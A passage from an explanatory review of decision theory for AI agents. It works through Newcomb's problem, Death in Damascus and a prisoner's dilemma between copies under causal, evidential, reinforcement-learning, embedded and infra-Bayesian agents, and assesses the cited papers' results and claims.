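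This result depends on a detail of the formal model. An agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice, which has no effect, and the model gives each option a 50% chance. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan for this idle choice as evidence too, which lowers its probability of carrying the parasite to 35%. Without the idle choice, the same calculation gives 51%, and the policy-evidential agent would also see the doctor. The probability is higher because most carriers never meet a kitten, so a plan not to pet one is only weak evidence about whether the agent is a carrier.

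The causal form can recommend one-boxing if the payoff is delayed, a case none of the examples covers. Suppose the agent takes its box or boxes now but opens them one step later. The formula treats the choice as an intervention when predicting the next percept, but by the following step the choice is part of the history and counts as evidence. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the causal agent takes one box merely because the payment comes later. To avoid this, the formula would have to treat every planned act as an intervention until the end of the plan.

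The causal agent's choice also depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can move all the uncertainty out of the hidden state and into the chances of the percepts without changing the probabilities of acts and percepts. The evidential agents' choices stay the same, but the causal agent now agrees with the action-evidential one. The model must give every act a positive probability, and the agent receives it ready-made. The three formulas therefore describe planning in a known environment, and they don't explain how an agent would learn that it faces a predictor.

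### Rewards that depend on the policy

A learner without any model of its environment can try acts and record the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens to such learners when something in the environment predicts what they will do. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the reward and the next state may depend on the agent's policy, which assigns each act a probability, as well as on its current state and act.

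In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the other box contains 5. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*. The average rewards are:

- Taking one box: 10*p*
- Taking both boxes: 10*p* + 5
- The policy as a whole: 5 + 5*p*

Taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one for every value of *p*, but the best policy is always to take one.

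A *value-based* learner estimates the reward of each act and mostly takes the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, which here means that it uses only acts that are best given that the learner follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on, and that it eventually stops taking acts that look worse, except in increasingly rare experiments. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so a learner that settles on a policy gets 5 per round instead of the 10 it would get by always taking one box.

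The learner may not settle on a policy, however. Suppose it estimates each act's value by its average reward so far. It has mostly taken one box, for an average of nearly 10, and then takes both boxes as a random experiment. The predictor expected one-boxing, so the box is almost certainly full and the learner gets 15. Taking both now has the higher average, so the learner switches. The predictor then predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, so the next reward is 5, which brings the average for both boxes down to 10. After another 5 the average is about 8.3, and the learner goes back to one box until its next experiment. If the experiments become rare enough, it takes one box nearly every time without ever settling on that policy. A learner that starts out taking both boxes keeps doing so, because when it experiments with one box, the box is empty and it gets nothing.

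A learner that stops experimenting altogether can settle on taking one box. For such a learner, Bell and colleagues prove only that all the acts it still takes must be equally good, which is trivially true if it always takes the same act. The learner keeps taking one box, the better policy, because it never finds out what taking both would pay.

These experiments measure how well an act does while the environment is still responding to the agent's current policy. The would-be security guard's random thefts had the same weakness. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving may do better in this trial. If the car then always drives carefully and other drivers learn this, they may cut it off more often,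 making its journeys longer than the trial suggested.

The result also depends on whether the predictor foresees each experiment or only how often experiments occur. In the more usual version, which differs only in this respect, the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way that surprises it. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary decision process. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box earns 9.9 on average and taking both earns 5.1, even when the choice is an experiment, so the same learner would learn to take one box.

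In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that picks the act it currently rates highest, except in rare experiments, never gives the two cities equal probability, so it can't settle on any policy. *Softmax* learners, which give every act a probability that rises with its estimated reward, can sometimes settle. In simulations of a version where being caught in Aleppo is less bad, they reliably settled on going there two-thirds of the time, provided they reduced their randomness slowly. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-act problem in which these learners can't settle.

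Their theorems cover learners that assign values to acts and have no model of the world. Most of the theorems also assume that rewards change smoothly with the policy. A learner that assigned values to whole policies could discover that one-boxing yields a reward of 10, since it would compare the average rewards of different policies.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues keep AIXI's method of learning, but their agent's hypotheses are *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its environment together. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and it updates on both. When it acts, it gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to act that way, which can change its beliefs about its environment, including other agents.

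The agent chooses acts using the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues. Meulemans and colleagues justify this choice partly on the grounds that the rule allows forms of cooperation that the causal rule doesn't, and that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions.

Even if an agent predicts its own acts, they matter as evidence only if it thinks that something else in the universe may resemble it. Self-AIXI, an earlier variant, predicts its own acts but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove, for a wide class of cases, that an agent that initially treats its policy and its environment as independent behaves exactly like one that stands outside its environment. They argue that an agent should consider such a resemblance possible, because a universe with two similar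 agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, and so gets more initial weight.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between an AI agent and its exact copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting dominates. But suppose the agent thinks the other will match its act with probability *m*, whichever act it chooses. Cooperating is then worth 2*m* and defecting is worth *m* + 3(1 − *m*) = 3 − 2*m*, so cooperating is better if *m* exceeds 75%. With an exact copy, *m* is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

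In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is best when the other players' policies are held fixed. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is best given the true similarities between the players, so a player considering a different policy may also expect the others to behave differently. Cooperation between copies can therefore be an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be best given that player's beliefs about the similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games, but they need further conditions to show that the agents approach an embedded equilibrium.

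The agents' predictions become accurate if they initially gave some weight to the true universe. This assumption is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agents themselves, which is why AIXI fails to meet it. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses that meets it, but only for idealised agents with access to mathematical objects that no ordinary program can compute.

Even then, the guarantee covers only histories that actually occur. An agent that always defects need not learn what its copy would have done if it had cooperated. It must give cooperation a positive probability for the prediction to be defined, but that doesn't make the prediction accurate. The five-and-ten agent that associated the $10 bill with cosmic-ray damage also met this condition. The agent's beliefs about cooperating may come from strange universes that its experience never rules out, and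 those beliefs could keep two copies defecting.

### Preparing for the worst case

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory for agents that can't expect any of their hypotheses to describe the world exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis, but an infra-Bayesian agent may leave some without probabilities and judge each policy by how it does under whichever of those is worst for it. Aryal, Azam and colleagues built a small working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

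Such an agent also learns differently from observations. When an observation rules out some possibilities, a Bayesian agent forgets what it would have received in them. The infra-Bayesian agent adds that value to its assessment of each hypothesis as a fixed bonus. Suppose a fair coin is about to land, and after tails the agent must choose between acts *x* and *y*:

| | Reward after heads | After tails, *x* | After tails, *y* |
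| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Before the toss, planning to do *x* is worth 5 under A and 3 under B, while planning to do *y* is worth 7 under A and 2 under B. The worst cases are 3 and 2, so the agent plans to do *x*. If it ignored the heads column after seeing tails, the worst cases would be 0 for *x* and 4 for *y*, and it would switch to *y*. With the bonus, it still prefers *x*, so it takes the coin into account but keeps its plan. If there is only one hypothesis of this kind, the bonus makes no difference and the agent updates like a Bayesian.

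Aryal and colleagues compared infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents in gambling problems with two arms to pull. In the first problem, one arm has a 30% to 70% chance of giving a reward and the other has a 40% to 80% chance, and an unknown mechanism resets both chances at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it at least a 40% chance. It does so even if the first arm has paid more so far, because the mechanism could lower that arm's chance to 30% at the next step. The agent still receives rewards through its percept channel, but it draws no conclusions from them. Some of the Bayesian agents preferred the first arm and risked a 30% chance. However, Aryal and colleagues had given these agents extreme initial beliefs, and they note that a Bayesian agent with evenly spread beliefs would also have chosen the second arm.

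In another problem, the higher-reward arm could be a trap with a small chance of a catastrophic loss. When 99% of the worlds had a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4.5% of runs. A Bayesian agent that took the best-looking arm did equally well if it started with the right probability of a trap, but suffered a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs if it started with a probability of 1%. When only 1% of the worlds had a trap, caution lowered the infra-Bayesian agent's reward. Its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent that started with the right probability.

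For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the probability *p* with which the agent takes one box. If its accuracy is *α*, it forecasts one-boxing with probability (2*α* − 1)*p* + (1 − *α*). A perfect predictor therefore forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and a predictor with an accuracy of 50% ignores the agent. The policy's expected reward is

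10 × [(2*α* − 1)*p* + (1 − *α*)] + (1 − *p*),

which rises with *p* if *α* exceeds 0.55. Over 1,000 simulated rounds at each level of accuracy, the agent took both boxes below this threshold and one box above it, and its average reward matched the best possible. By the formula, that is 6 with a predictor that guesses at random, 9 with one that is 90% accurate, and 10 with a perfect one. At 90% accuracy, always taking both boxes would yield 2.

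They claim in their abstract that the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents" in Newcomb's problem, but they ran no other agent on it. They argue that CDT would take both boxes, and they accept that EDT would take one, though for what they consider the wrong reason. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the new agent earns more than an EDT agent.

It also doesn't test learning or worst-case reasoning. The agent knows the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the forecast depends on *p* from the start, so it has nothing to learn and no competing hypotheses to guard against. An ordinary agent with the same information would make the same choices if it compared the expected rewards of policies. The infra-Bayesian agent takes one box because its designers let it choose a policy and told it that the predictor reads that policy.
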